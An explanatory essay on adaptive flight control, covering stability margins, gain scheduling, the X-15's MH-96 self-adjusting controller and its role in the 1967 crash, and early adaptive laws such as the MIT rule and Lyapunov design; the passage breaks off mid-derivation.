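# Stability and Certification of Adaptive Flight Control, and What It Teaches About AI Controllers That Learn

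## What an adaptive flight controller does and why it is hard to approve

An adaptive flight controller changes its own settings during flight according to how the aircraft responds. With most flight controllers, engineers choose the settings on the ground, test them and then leave them unchanged. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea of a self-adjusting controller to the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft had begun to fly over such a wide range of conditions that constant settings might suit only a small part of it. Engineers have flown many adaptive controllers since then, including one aboard an X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967. However, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration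 (FAA), which approves civil aircraft in the United States, had not certified any adaptive controller for use in the national airspace.

Machine learning has since raised the same difficulty. NASA's *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* says that traditional systems have an established but expensive path to certification, while for AI-enabled systems "it is not clear if a path exists". Adaptive flight control is easier to follow, because a single number in a single control loop is enough to show the source of the difficulty.

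### A feedback loop in numbers

A flight controller works by feedback. It measures the aircraft's motion, compares the measurement with the pilot's command, and moves a control surface to reduce the difference. One such motion is pitch rate, the speed at which the nose swings up or down. If the pilot pulls the stick to command 5 degrees per second, nose up, and a gyroscope measures 3, the error is 2 degrees per second. The controller multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain, to get the movement of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft. With a gain of 0.5, the elevator moves 1 degree. The nose then swings faster, the error shrinks, and the elevator eases back as the controller repeats the calculation many times a second.

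The effect of 1 degree of elevator depends heavily on the aircraft's speed and altitude. *Aircraft Stability and Control Data* (Teper, 1969), compiled for NASA, gives figures for ten aircraft, including the A-4D, a small naval attack jet. At sea level and Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound), 1 degree of elevator gives the A-4D a pitch acceleration of 13.7 degrees per second per second. At sea level and Mach 0.85, the figure is 64. At 15,000 feet and Mach 0.4, it is 7.4, so the same tail movement is nearly nine times as powerful in one ordinary flight condition as in another.

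Aerodynamic force grows with air density and with the square of speed, which engineers combine into one quantity called dynamic pressure. Going from Mach 0.4 to Mach 0.85 multiplies the square of the speed by 4.5 and the elevator's effect by 4.7.

The strength of the whole loop is the gain multiplied by the elevator's effect. At sea level and Mach 0.4 it is 0.5 times 13.7, or about 6.9, so the error shrinks by roughly two thirds in 0.15 seconds. At Mach 0.85 the strength is 32 and the same correction takes 0.03 seconds. By this calculation alone, the faster correction looks like an improvement.

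### Why a strong loop oscillates

It stops being an improvement once the loop contains a delay, as every real loop does. Sensors, filters, the computer and the actuator (the device that moves the surface) each take some time. If they take 0.1 seconds in total, the elevator responds to the error from 0.1 seconds earlier. At Mach 0.85 the nose reaches the commanded rate in well under that time, and the elevator keeps pushing it up. The correction in the other direction is also late, and larger, so each swing overshoots by more than the last.

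When a small ripple in the pitch rate repeats every 0.4 seconds, a delay of 0.1 seconds makes the controller's correction a quarter of a cycle late. The correction falls another quarter cycle behind because the elevator produces acceleration, which takes time to build up into a rate. At half a cycle late, the correction reinforces the ripple instead of opposing it. The ripple then grows if it comes back larger after a trip round the loop, and dies away if it comes back smaller. Electronic Design's *Stability Criteria Of A Control System* puts the dividing line at a loop gain of exactly one combined with a phase reversal of 180 degrees, or half a cycle. A pure delay affects only the phase, because it shifts a wave in time without changing its size.

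Engineers measure how far a loop is from instability in two ways. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable. In the example at sea level and Mach 0.4, the ripple comes back at 0.44 of its original size, so the gain margin is 2.3. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate with its gain unchanged. Here it is about 51 degrees, or a further 0.13 seconds of delay. O'Reilly's *Process Control*, a textbook on controlling industrial plants, recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, so by its standard the loop is slightly short on both.

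The table repeats the calculation with Teper's elevator figures and the assumed delay of 0.1 seconds. The calculation leaves out the aircraft's own resistance to pitching, among other things, so the table shows the trend but not the A-4D's real margins.

| Flight condition | Pitch acceleration per degree of elevator (degrees/s²) | Gain margin if the gain stays at 0.5 | Gain that would keep the margin at 2.3 |
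|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level, Mach 0.4 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| Sea level, Mach 0.85 | 64.0 | 0.5 (unstable) | 0.11 |
| 15,000 feet, Mach 0.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 0.93 |
| 35,000 feet, Mach 0.6 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 0.85 |

In the equations an unstable oscillation grows forever, but in an aircraft something limits it, often the actuator, which can move the surface only so far and so fast. The oscillation may then continue at a steady size, which engineers call a limit cycle. The actuator's top speed also causes a problem. To swing the elevator 5 degrees either way every 0.4 seconds, the actuator must at moments reach 79 degrees per second. If it can reach only 40, it falls behind its commands, which is called rate limiting. This lag adds delay to a loop that can tolerate no more, so a disturbance large enough to saturate the actuator can destabilise a controller that works well with small ones.

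### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive gains

The crudest way to handle changing air conditions is to use one fixed gain. It must be low enough for the worst case in the table, which limits it to 0.11. At 15,000 feet and Mach 0.4, the aircraft would then take more than a second to make a correction that should take 0.15 seconds.

Gain scheduling is the usual solution. Engineers design a conventional controller, work out suitable gains for a finite set of flight conditions, and store them. In flight, the computer measures conditions such as airspeed and altitude and looks up the matching gains. Teper's diagram of the stabilisation system on one version of the A-4D shows gains that vary with indicated airspeed, an instrument reading that follows dynamic pressure. Dynamic pressure alone is not always enough to set the gains. At 15,000 feet, the A-4D's elevator has the same effect at Mach 1.0 as at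 Mach 0.9, although dynamic pressure is nearly a quarter higher. *Gain Scheduling*, Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides from Lund University, shows a pitch controller whose gains depend on airspeed, height and Mach number together. Makers of fly-by-wire airliners, in which a computer moves the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick, also use gain scheduling. Dionne (2022) calls the method extensively proven, though slow and costly.

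Gain scheduling is attractive because the controller has constant gains at any one flight condition, so engineers can compute its margins and test it in flight there. But good margins at every fixed condition do not guarantee stability while the condition is changing. Bernhardsson and Åström reproduce an example, published by Shamma and Athans in 1991, in which a scheduled controller has good margins and the same well-behaved response at every fixed condition, yet the system becomes unstable when the condition swings back and forth quickly. Several theorems rule out this instability if the condition changes slowly, and in practice engineers rely on the change being slow.

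A schedule also covers only what its designers foresaw. Suppose damage roughly halves the effect of the A-4D's elevator at sea level. One degree of elevator now does roughly what it normally does at 15,000 feet, so the right gain is about 0.93. But airspeed and altitude have not changed, so the computer keeps supplying a gain of 0.5. Jacklin bases the argument for adaptation on cases like this, because a table that listed every degree of surface failure and every kind of damage would need infinitely many entries.

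An adaptive controller adjusts itself according to how the aircraft responds, which a gain schedule does not take into account. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit the first engineering definition to Drenick and Shahbender, who in 1957 described a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The most common standard for performance is a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond to each command. For example, the formula might require the nose to be moving at 3.2 degrees per second 0.15 seconds after a command of 5 degrees per second. The damaged aircraft, with its gain still at 0.5, reaches only about 2.1. The controller uses that difference to raise the gain until the aircraft's response matches the formula. It can do this without airspeed or altitude readings and without a diagnosis of the damage.

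Annaswamy and Fradkov write the typical adaptive controller as two equations. The first computes the control movement from the current parameters and the available measurements, as any controller does. The second, called the adaptive law, sets how fast and in which direction the parameters change.

There are two broad ways to build that law. Direct adaptation adjusts the controller's parameters straight from the error, as in the example just given. Indirect adaptation first estimates how the aircraft responds and then redesigns the controller to suit. In the same example, an indirect controller would compare elevator movements with the accelerations that follow, estimate that a degree of elevator now yields 7.4 instead of 13.7, and calculate a gain of 0.93 from that estimate. *Adaptive Control* (2024) traces the direct approach to model-reference systems for aircraft, and the indirect approach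 probably to Kalman's 1958 work on digital process control. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) describes the direct approach as simpler and less computationally demanding, but also reports concerns about relying on it for serious missions.

One such concern is how fast the controller adapts. If the adaptive law works slowly, the gain is out of date whenever conditions change. An A-4D that had adapted to 0.93 at 15,000 feet and then dived to sea level at the same Mach number would arrive with a gain margin of 1.2 and keep it until the law had lowered the gain. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* warns that aggressive learning, like high gain, can drive actuators to their limits and excite unmodeled dynamics, which are aircraft behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. Jacklin notes that rapid learning also often produces high-frequency oscillation, especially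 where the measurements are noisy, and that engineers usually find the compromise between slow and fast adaptation only by trial in detailed simulation.

Estimation is hard in smooth flight under good control because the elevator barely moves, and an estimator that tries to relate tiny movements to tiny responses ends up fitting sensor noise. Jacklin describes two remedies, both with drawbacks. Engineers can add a disturbance to the controls, which improves the estimate but makes the aircraft fly worse, or they can switch the learning off when the error is small. Feldbaum had identified the underlying conflict by 1960. A controller for an uncertain system has to probe to learn and be cautious to stay stable, and too much of either interferes with the other.

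### What a test before flight can establish

NASA's *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* (2003) defines software certification as an authority's legal recognition that a product complies with its requirements. According to a study by Rockwell Collins and SIFT, certification in civil aviation is based on the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

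According to Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, engineers design a conventional controller against a mathematical model of the aircraft, show that it is stable on that model, check that the software implements the design exactly, and validate the whole system by flight test. The model never exactly matches an individual aircraft, which has its own dents, paint, dirt and weight distribution. The gain and phase margins allow for the difference.

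Adaptation undermines this reasoning because a margin or a flight test describes a controller with one set of gains. An adaptive controller that passed its tests with a gain of 0.5 may be flying with 0.93 an hour later, and the evidence collected before take-off would then describe a controller no longer in use. Jacklin says that gain and phase margins have no meaning for a system that changes its gains in flight, because the system is never constant, though he allows that engineers can still compute them one moment at a time in simulation. Engineers also can't test all the possible gains in advance, because the gain at a given speed and height depends on everything that has happened earlier in the flight and may differ each time the aircraft returns to that condition.

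The adaptive law itself stays the same while the gains change, so the controller and the law together form one fixed system. In principle, engineers could show once, before flight, that this system is safe for every gain the law might produce. But the combined system is nonlinear even when the aircraft is linear, and the margins that work well for constant gains do not carry over to it. Showing that it is safe therefore requires a mathematical proof about the law, which is valid only where its assumptions about the aircraft hold.

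## The X-15's self-adjusting controller and the crash of 1967

Engineers flew the first adaptive controllers without such a proof. In 1956 the US Air Force concluded from theoretical studies that a self-adjusting flight controller was feasible. Contract studies the next year led to trials on the F-94 and F-101 jet fighters. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), these trials had convinced the government by 1958 that the idea was practical, but the fighters covered too narrow a range of flight conditions to test it fully.

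The X-15 flew in a far wider range of conditions than the A-4D. A B-52 bomber carried this single-seat rocket plane to about 45,000 feet and released it. In about twelve minutes of free flight, it could reach six times the speed of sound or climb above 350,000 feet before gliding to a landing at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Dynamic pressure ranged from practically zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot, whereas it varies by a factor of about nine in the A-4D conditions tabulated earlier. At the top of a high flight, there was too little air for the tail surfaces to have any effect, so small rocket motors, called reaction controls, turned the aircraft instead.

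In June 1959 the Air Force awarded a contract for an adaptive controller for the X-15. The result was the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, originally designed for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane. It was installed in the third of the three X-15s in the summer of 1961 and first flew on 20 December of that year. The other two aircraft kept a simpler system whose gains the pilot set by hand. The X-15 had first flown in 1959 without the MH-96, but some later papers blur the two dates. For example, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, introduces the X-15 as an early adaptive aircraft that first flew in 1959.

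### How the MH-96 found its gain

The MH-96 had separate loops for pitch, roll and yaw. In pitch and roll, the stick's position commanded a rate of rotation, and a simple circuit served as the reference model. Each model was a first-order lag, so the desired rate moved quickly towards the commanded rate at first and then more and more slowly. It closed 63% of the gap in one time constant, which was half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.

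Gyroscopes measured the aircraft's actual rate of rotation. The MH-96 subtracted it from the model's rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and sent the result to servos that drove the tail's hydraulic actuators. It used a very high gain to make the aircraft follow the model, because at a high enough gain the aircraft's own aerodynamics hardly affect its response. Suppose an aircraft settles at a steady rate of rotation when a surface moves to a steady angle. Let L be that steady rate per degree of surface movement, multiplied by the gain. The aircraft then achieves L/(1 + L) of the model's rate. With L at 1 it achieves 50%, and damage that halved the surface's effect would cut this to 33%. With L at 10 it achieves 91%, and the same damage would cut this only to 83%. The designers wanted a loop that could respond three to five times as fast as the model.

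The highest usable gain is the one at which the loop begins to oscillate. NASA called this the critical gain, and it falls as dynamic pressure rises. The MH-96 found it by trial, throughout the flight. A circuit called the gain changer raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared in the loop, and then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek and colleagues, who rebuilt the MH-96 in simulation, write the rule in one line:

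y = |G δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which the loop is likely to oscillate, and k is the largest oscillation that the designers would accept. When y is positive, the gain comes down, and when y is negative, the gain goes up. The adaptation depended only on the size of the oscillation. It did not use airspeed, altitude, or the difference between the aircraft and the MH-96's reference model.

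This design departed sharply from the textbook standard for stability margins. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, point out that the MH-96 ran with essentially no gain margin by design, and that its designers gave no explicit attention to phase margin. This was safe only while the gain changer could measure the oscillation correctly and lower the gain in time.

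### What the hardware did to the idea

Trouble began when engineers connected the electronics to a ground simulator that contained a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls. The linkages had more slack than those of the F-101. The slack absorbed very small servo movements before they reached the tail, so the loop was in effect open and could not oscillate at any gain. The gain changer detected no oscillation and kept raising the gain. When a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, the loop closed with a gain far above critical and the pilot's controls shook. Engineers reduced the shaking by restricting hydraulic flow in the servos and making the gain fall faster once an oscillation began.

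The flow restrictors were there because the servos could command the tail surfaces to move faster than the actuators' limit of 26 degrees per second. In the simulator, the aircraft followed a small roll command closely, but a large one drove the actuators to their top speed, the response fell well short of the model, and the aircraft slid sideways. The X-15's horizontal tail made this worse because its two halves moved together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to roll it, so a pitch command that used all the available speed left none for roll.

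The most awkward compromise came very late in development. On a flight with the older, lower-gain system, the controls had set the horizontal tail vibrating at its structural frequency. *A Study of Two Proposed Stabilization Techniques* (1961) had already compared two ways to deal with such problems in the older system: a notch filter, which removes signals in a narrow band of frequencies, and feedback from hydraulic pressure. Because the MH-96 used much higher gains, it needed an extremely deep notch filter to keep the structure from vibrating. But a notch filter also delays signals at frequencies below the band it removes, and the extra lag produced limit cycles in the control loop. To reduce the lag, the engineers had to let more of the structural vibration through. They found an acceptable balance only by lowering the MH-96's whole range of gains.

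### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 flew on seven acceptance flights and then on 58 more with nine pilots. NASA found that it gave nearly the same response in almost all conditions, although its designers had not known the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately beforehand. It still worked when the aircraft carried wing-tip pods, and when a heat-resistant coating left one half of the tail an inch thicker than the other. On the simulator, engineers changed the X-15's stability until a pilot could not fly it unaided, and the MH-96 still made the handling acceptable if the gain was near its critical value.

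For much of a flight, pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally. The fixed-gain aircraft's damping varied, but throughout the denser air it was strong enough that pilots did not notice. The adaptive aircraft did better on re-entry because the MH-96's high gain took effect earlier in the descent and removed most of the wobble before the aircraft began to decelerate sharply. With the fixed-gain system, the wobble often lasted into the period of rapidly rising load, when its frequency was changing and a badly timed correction by the pilot could make it worse. In an assessment at the end of NASA's report, a pilot called the adaptive aircraft vastly superior during re-entry and above the atmosphere, chiefly because it left him free to attend to other things. The benefit may have been mostly a lighter workload. In *Summary of High-Altitude and Entry Flight Control Experience*,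 a 1966 NASA paper, Holleman reported that pilots performed similarly with every type of reaction control on the X-15, and about as well as the automatic hold modes.

Over the 65 flights, NASA counted two lasting failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Maintenance crews on the ground found eight more failed components, for which the remaining channel had compensated by raising its gain. NASA reasonably counted this as reliability, but it also meant that a pilot could fly with a damaged controller and feel no difference in how the aircraft handled.

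The gain was often wrong. According to NASA's report, the MH-96 did not operate near critical gain most of the time. On re-entry, the gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but slack in the linkages delayed the fall, so the gain could stay at its maximum when the aircraft already needed much less. Turbulence, structural vibration, busy piloting and electrical noise could make the gain too low. They put signals into the gain changer's frequency band, and it lowered the gain because it could not distinguish them from a real oscillation. Pilots usually noticed neither error, but in one case that NASA describes, electrical noise degraded the MH-96 so badly that the pilot took over the reaction controls manually.

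Neil Armstrong had a different kind of trouble on the MH-96's fourth flight, on 20 April 1962. During re-entry, his X-15 bounced off the denser air at about 90,000 feet and went well off its planned course. Lorenzo and colleagues quote a finding that Armstrong was pushing the stick to lower the nose while being opposed by an automatic mode he had engaged to hold the wing's angle to the airflow. Flight data also show a limit cycle in roll 30 seconds before the bounce. In their own reconstruction, the yaw gain stays at its maximum for the entire flight and still does not provide good damping, a problem that no gain within the permitted range would have fixed.

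On two other flights, the X-15 became briefly uncontrollable in roll. The record of one begins with a fairly modest pitch command and some roll at the same time. The pitch gain was already at its maximum, far above critical, so even this saturated the electronics, pushing their signals to the largest value they could carry.

A made-up example shows why saturation mattered. Suppose the electronics can carry signals between −10 and +10 units. A ripple of 2 units either way, on top of a steady signal of 5, moves between 3 and 7, and the filter detects it easily. On top of a steady signal of 15, the ripple should move between 13 and 17, but the electronics deliver a constant 10, so the filter detects no oscillation even though the aircraft is still oscillating. On the X-15, the gain changer then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The oscillation grew until the actuators reached their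 top speed, and then sustained itself. The lag of the saturated actuators took away damping in pitch, and because pitch control was using all the tail's available movement, none was left for roll control.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force flew the MH-96's 65th flight. He was to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out a full programme of experiments. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* lists among them a traversing probe, which sat in a pod on the right wing tip and had not operated on a high-altitude flight before. The managers had not required tests of such equipment under high-altitude conditions because they did not regard it as critical to the flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events to the second.

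The B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor drive began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for the next 2 minutes and 46 seconds. At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and its instruments. Six seconds later he switched the main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He also switched the source of several other readings to the inertial flight-data system, whose malfunction lights were still on.

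Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 the pilot rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than the plan allowed. The nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. The ground controller answered that he was looking good and right on his heading. The X-15 passed its highest point at about 10:32:51, pointing 15 degrees to the right of its flight path by Dydek and colleagues' account.

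At 10:33:05 Adams took over the reaction controls directly, using a stick on his left. He did not disengage the MH-96, although the procedure required it, and he did not correct the yaw. Barshi and colleagues think he was reading the attitude display as if it were in its normal mode. If so, he was correcting an error that did not exist. At 10:33:39 he said the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5.

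The X-15 turned three times and came out of the spin at 10:34:30. It was now at about 118,000 feet, upside down, in a 45-degree dive at Mach 4.7. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that drove the tail surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. At 10:34:54 the aircraft began to break up at around 65,000 feet, under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. Adams died in the accident.

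The air is about twelve times as dense at 65,000 feet, the bottom of the dive, as at 118,000 feet, the top. At the same speed, each degree of tail movement would therefore have had about twelve times the effect at the bottom. A gain that was right at 118,000 feet would have been many times too high less than half a minute later, unless the gain changer kept lowering it.

Barshi and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the ground team, earlier in the flight. Every telemetry channel had become erratic at 10:31:07, one controller had noticed a disagreement with the radar, and another had reported that the pilot seemed to have a control problem. They conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if the ground had ended the mission then. The official accident board had speculated about vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that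 the board recommended a heading display for the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

### Did the adaptation break the aircraft?

Popular accounts tend to blame the adaptive controller. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), for example, attributes the oscillation in the dive to the "Honeywell adaptive flight control system". NASA (2015) more carefully describes the control system as contributing to an accident that began with an electrical fault in an experiment. Both leave open whether the trouble came from the MH-96 changing its own gain or from some other part of the control system.

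There is little dispute that the control system destroyed the X-15, or at least made it impossible to save. NASA wrote in its 1971 report that saturation in one axis removed control in another immediately after the spin, as it had on the two earlier flights. Without damping, the motions left over from the spin continued until the loads exceeded the strength of the structure. Barshi and colleagues go further and attribute the destructive loads to the limit cycle, which means the controller produced the violent motion rather than failing to stop it. In both accounts, the X-15 had come out of the spin and the controls then prevented a recovery. Barshi and colleagues add that the limit cycle would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96.

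The role of adaptation is harder to determine. NASA's explanation of the earlier incidents implicates it, because the gain changer stopped detecting the oscillation and raised the gain above critical. NASA lists operation above critical gain, together with saturation and slack in the mechanism, among the disadvantages that the flights revealed. If the gain changer did the same in the dive, adaptation was a direct cause.

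Later investigators at NASA concluded that adaptation had not caused the loss. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) reviewed the case in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which carries out independent technical assessments, and Orr published another paper in 2017. Both publications instead blamed the structural filters, whose designers had not accounted for rate limiting. The evidence in the 1971 report is enough to make this mechanism plausible. The filters had already added enough lag to cause limit cycles in development. Rate limiting adds more lag, and the loop had too little phase margin left to tolerate it. A controller with the same filters and a constant gain of the same size would have been at risk of the same oscillation.

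The record of X-15 flights without adaptive control gives this some support. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) covers the X-15's first 45 flights, before the MH-96 flew, and reports a limit cycle, mainly in roll, at high dynamic pressure. So an X-15 could oscillate without an adaptive gain. But the pilots lived with that residual oscillation, so it doesn't show that a fixed-gain X-15 would have broken up in Adams's dive.

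Orr had both unusual expertise and a stake in the 2014 review's conclusion. A speaker's biography from ACGSC, a committee of aerospace control engineers, describes him as the review's technical lead and as a flight control specialist for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, whose adaptive controller borrows from the MH-96. NASA commissioned the review alongside flight tests of that controller. But NASA had already reported the compromise over the filters four decades earlier, before the rocket's controller existed.

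Everyone accepts that the surfaces reached their rate limit and that the loop then oscillated. NASA's 1971 account puts more weight on the size of the gain, and Orr's on the lag in the loop, but it is the combination that makes a loop unstable. Simulating the dive with the gain fixed at several values would help to separate their effects. "Adaptation" can mean either the act of changing the gain or the rule that governs the changes. The act may well have been harmless in the dive, but the rule is harder to defend because it kept the gain as high as the loop could bear, which left no margin for extra lag from a saturated actuator. An adaptive controller does not have to follow that rule, and the crash is much weaker evidence against adaptive controllers that keep a margin.

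Adaptation may have done more harm near the top of the flight than in the dive. The MH-96 switched on the reaction controls when its gain was high, because a high gain meant that the air was too thin for the tail to work. Electrical noise lowered the gain, and a low enough gain switched the reaction controls off. Barshi and colleagues report that Adams had only intermittent reaction control while he rocked the wings, and suggest that the effort may have kept him from noticing the yaw. They list as a contributing factor that the adaptive gain control allowed a fault in the system to interfere with the pilot's control of the aircraft. This is compatible with Orr's finding about the limit cycle, but it means that adaptation cannot be ruled out as a factor in the accident.

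### A modern controller on the same flight

Dydek and colleagues asked whether a later generation of adaptive control could have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with their reconstruction of the MH-96 and replaced the pilot with an automatic controller to hold the planned altitude and speed. They had no flight recordings from the accident, so they reconstructed the events from the radio transcript. At 80 seconds into the flight, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance.

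The simulated X-15 drifted in heading, paused at about 15 degrees near its highest point, then left its planned path and fell into a spinning dive. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007), the master's thesis that preceded the paper, also shows an undamped oscillation between 250 and 275 seconds that kept the gain changer from setting the gain correctly. In the actual flight, the limit cycle began 270 seconds after launch.

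The resemblance is striking, but the simulation differed from the flight in several ways. The simulated wing-rocking was not excessive. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did recover and met the limit cycle only afterwards. The authors attribute this difference to piloting techniques outside the controller's scope. They also say the model probably loses accuracy soon after the dive begins, between 250 and 300 seconds, which is when the oscillation appears. In addition, the simulated surface stays weak until the end, but the real arcing had stopped 44 seconds before the limit cycle started. The simulation therefore shows that a large and lasting loss of control power could defeat the MH-96, but not whether anything like this happened in 1967.

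They then tested a new controller under the same failure. Its core is a conventional design with gains scheduled at ten points along the planned flight path. An adaptive part adds a correction, using a law from Lyapunov-based design, a method that also supplies a proof of stability. The new controller also handles saturation differently. When a control surface reaches the end of its travel, some of the difference between the aircraft and the reference model arises because the surface can move no further. A law that treated this difference as a sign of wrong parameters would keep changing them to no effect. The new controller calculates that share of the error from the surfaces' known limits, subtracts it, and adapts only to the remainder. Another term pulls the parameters back if they exceed a set bound.

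In the simulated failure, the right-hand surface acted as if it could move only 6 degrees either way instead of 30. The new controller spent long periods at or near its limits but still completed the flight about as well as it did with no failure. Based on this result, Dydek and colleagues claim that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely with present-day controllers.

That is far more than the simulation can support. It covers one planned path, with and without one kind of failure, and the gains are scheduled only along that path. The simulated pilot has no attitude display to misread. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of better adaptation, because the new design measures more of the aircraft's motion and has a stronger conventional controller underneath. The paper doesn't report how that conventional controller performs alone in the failure case.

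Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, are more cautious and describe how the controller and the aircraft "might have led to" the crash. They say their redesign accommodates magnitude saturation, which occurs when a control surface can move no further. In Adams's dive the surfaces were also moving as fast as they could, but the actuators in the 2008 simulation have a stated limit only on how far they can move, not on how fast.

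## From trial-and-error tuning to proofs of stability, 1968 to 1980

After the X-15 crash, some of the people who knew the MH-96 best doubted that most aircraft needed an adaptive controller. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh reviewed the evidence from NASA's Flight Research Center, where Milton Thompson had flown the X-15. They concluded that adaptive systems had not substantially improved handling, even in an aircraft with the X-15's range of speed and altitude.

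The designers had wanted the aircraft to respond identically in all conditions, but pilots hardly noticed that it did. A pilot decides what motion he wants, moves the stick, and moves it further if the aircraft does too little, so he rarely knows how far the stick has gone. Pilots also hadn't noticed the steadier damping in denser air. Most of what they did notice came from the stick commanding a rate of rotation, which a fixed-gain controller can also provide. On landing, for example, the controller held the nose up by itself as the aircraft slowed, and pilots ended up pushing the stick when they expected to pull.

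Thompson and Welsh pointed out that fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6. If one gain was not enough, engineers could schedule it or provide a few fixed settings. They questioned whether the operational aircraft that already had adaptive controllers needed them. They also argued that adaptation "cannot be absolved" of the X-15 crash, because large signals had kept the gain changer from lowering the pitch gain in the dive.

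This is a good argument for gain scheduling wherever engineers know the aerodynamics in advance, which covers most production aircraft. It is weaker for damaged aircraft, for which engineers have no schedule. Even then, an engineer would want some assurance that the adaptive law would not make things worse, and the early designers had none. Åström's 2018 lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, call the period a "brave era" in which people would "develop an idea, hack a system and fly it".

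### The MIT rule

Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed the best-known early law for model-reference systems in the late 1950s. Engineers call it the MIT rule:

dk/dt = −γ · e · (∂e/∂k)

Here k is the gain, e is the aircraft's response minus the reference model's, and γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. The last term is the sensitivity, which is how much e would change if k were slightly larger. If the aircraft is responding too little and more gain would help, the rule raises the gain. Like gradient descent, it changes k in the direction that reduces the squared error.

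But the sensitivity describes an aircraft that has always had the larger gain. A real aircraft takes time to respond to a change in gain, and the rule keeps changing the gain in the meantime. Adaptation is therefore a second feedback loop with its own lag, and it can oscillate like the loops described earlier.

In a made-up example, an adjustable multiplier scales the pilot's command, and the aircraft's rate of rotation follows the scaled command through two successive one-second lags. The correct multiplier is 1. When the pilot holds a steady command of c degrees per second and the reference model has settled at c, the sensitivity is also c, so the rule changes the multiplier at a rate of −γ · c · e, where e is the error. The error is also proportional to c, so the strength of the adaptation loop is γc².

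A ripple that repeats every 6.3 seconds returns through this loop half a cycle late and γc²/2 times its original size, where c is the command in degrees per second. With γ at 0.1, the ripple returns at 0.8 times its size and dies away when the command is 4 degrees per second, but at 5 degrees per second it returns at 1.25 times its size and grows. An engineer who tuned γ on gentle manoeuvres would therefore not have seen the instability.

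Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, described the rule as popular because it was ready-made, although its basis was heuristic. He noted that even quite simple systems could become unstable for certain inputs. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, still listed the rule's unpredictable failure among the problems that engineers had to explain and fix before anyone could have confidence in the technology.

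### A function that cannot increase

Parks based his alternative on the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The engineer looks for a function that is zero when there is no error and positive otherwise, then chooses the adaptive law so that this function can never increase. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that the MIT rule, in hindsight, uses only part of such a function, since it includes the error in performance but not the error in the parameters. Lindorff and Carroll, in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, credit Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first adaptive laws of this kind.

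The damaged A-4D from earlier is simple enough to show the whole derivation. Let q be its pitch rate and r the pilot's command. The controller moves the elevator by k(r − q) degrees, and each degree produces a pitch acceleration of b, so

dq/dt = b · k · (r − q)

The reference model has the same form, with the response that the undamaged aircraft had:

dq_m/dt = a · (r − q_m), with a = 0.5 × 13.7 = 6.85

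If the engineer knew b, the right gain would be k* = a/b. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the tracking error, e = q − q_m:

de/dt = −a · e + b · (k − k*) · (r − q)

Left alone, the first term makes the error die away. The second term feeds it for as long as the gain is wrong. Now add the squared tracking error to the squared gain error, suitably weighted:

V = e² + (b/γ) · (k − k*)²

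Differentiating V and substituting the error equation gives

dV/dt = −2a · e² + 2b · (k − k*) · [e · (r − q) + (1/γ) · dk/dt]

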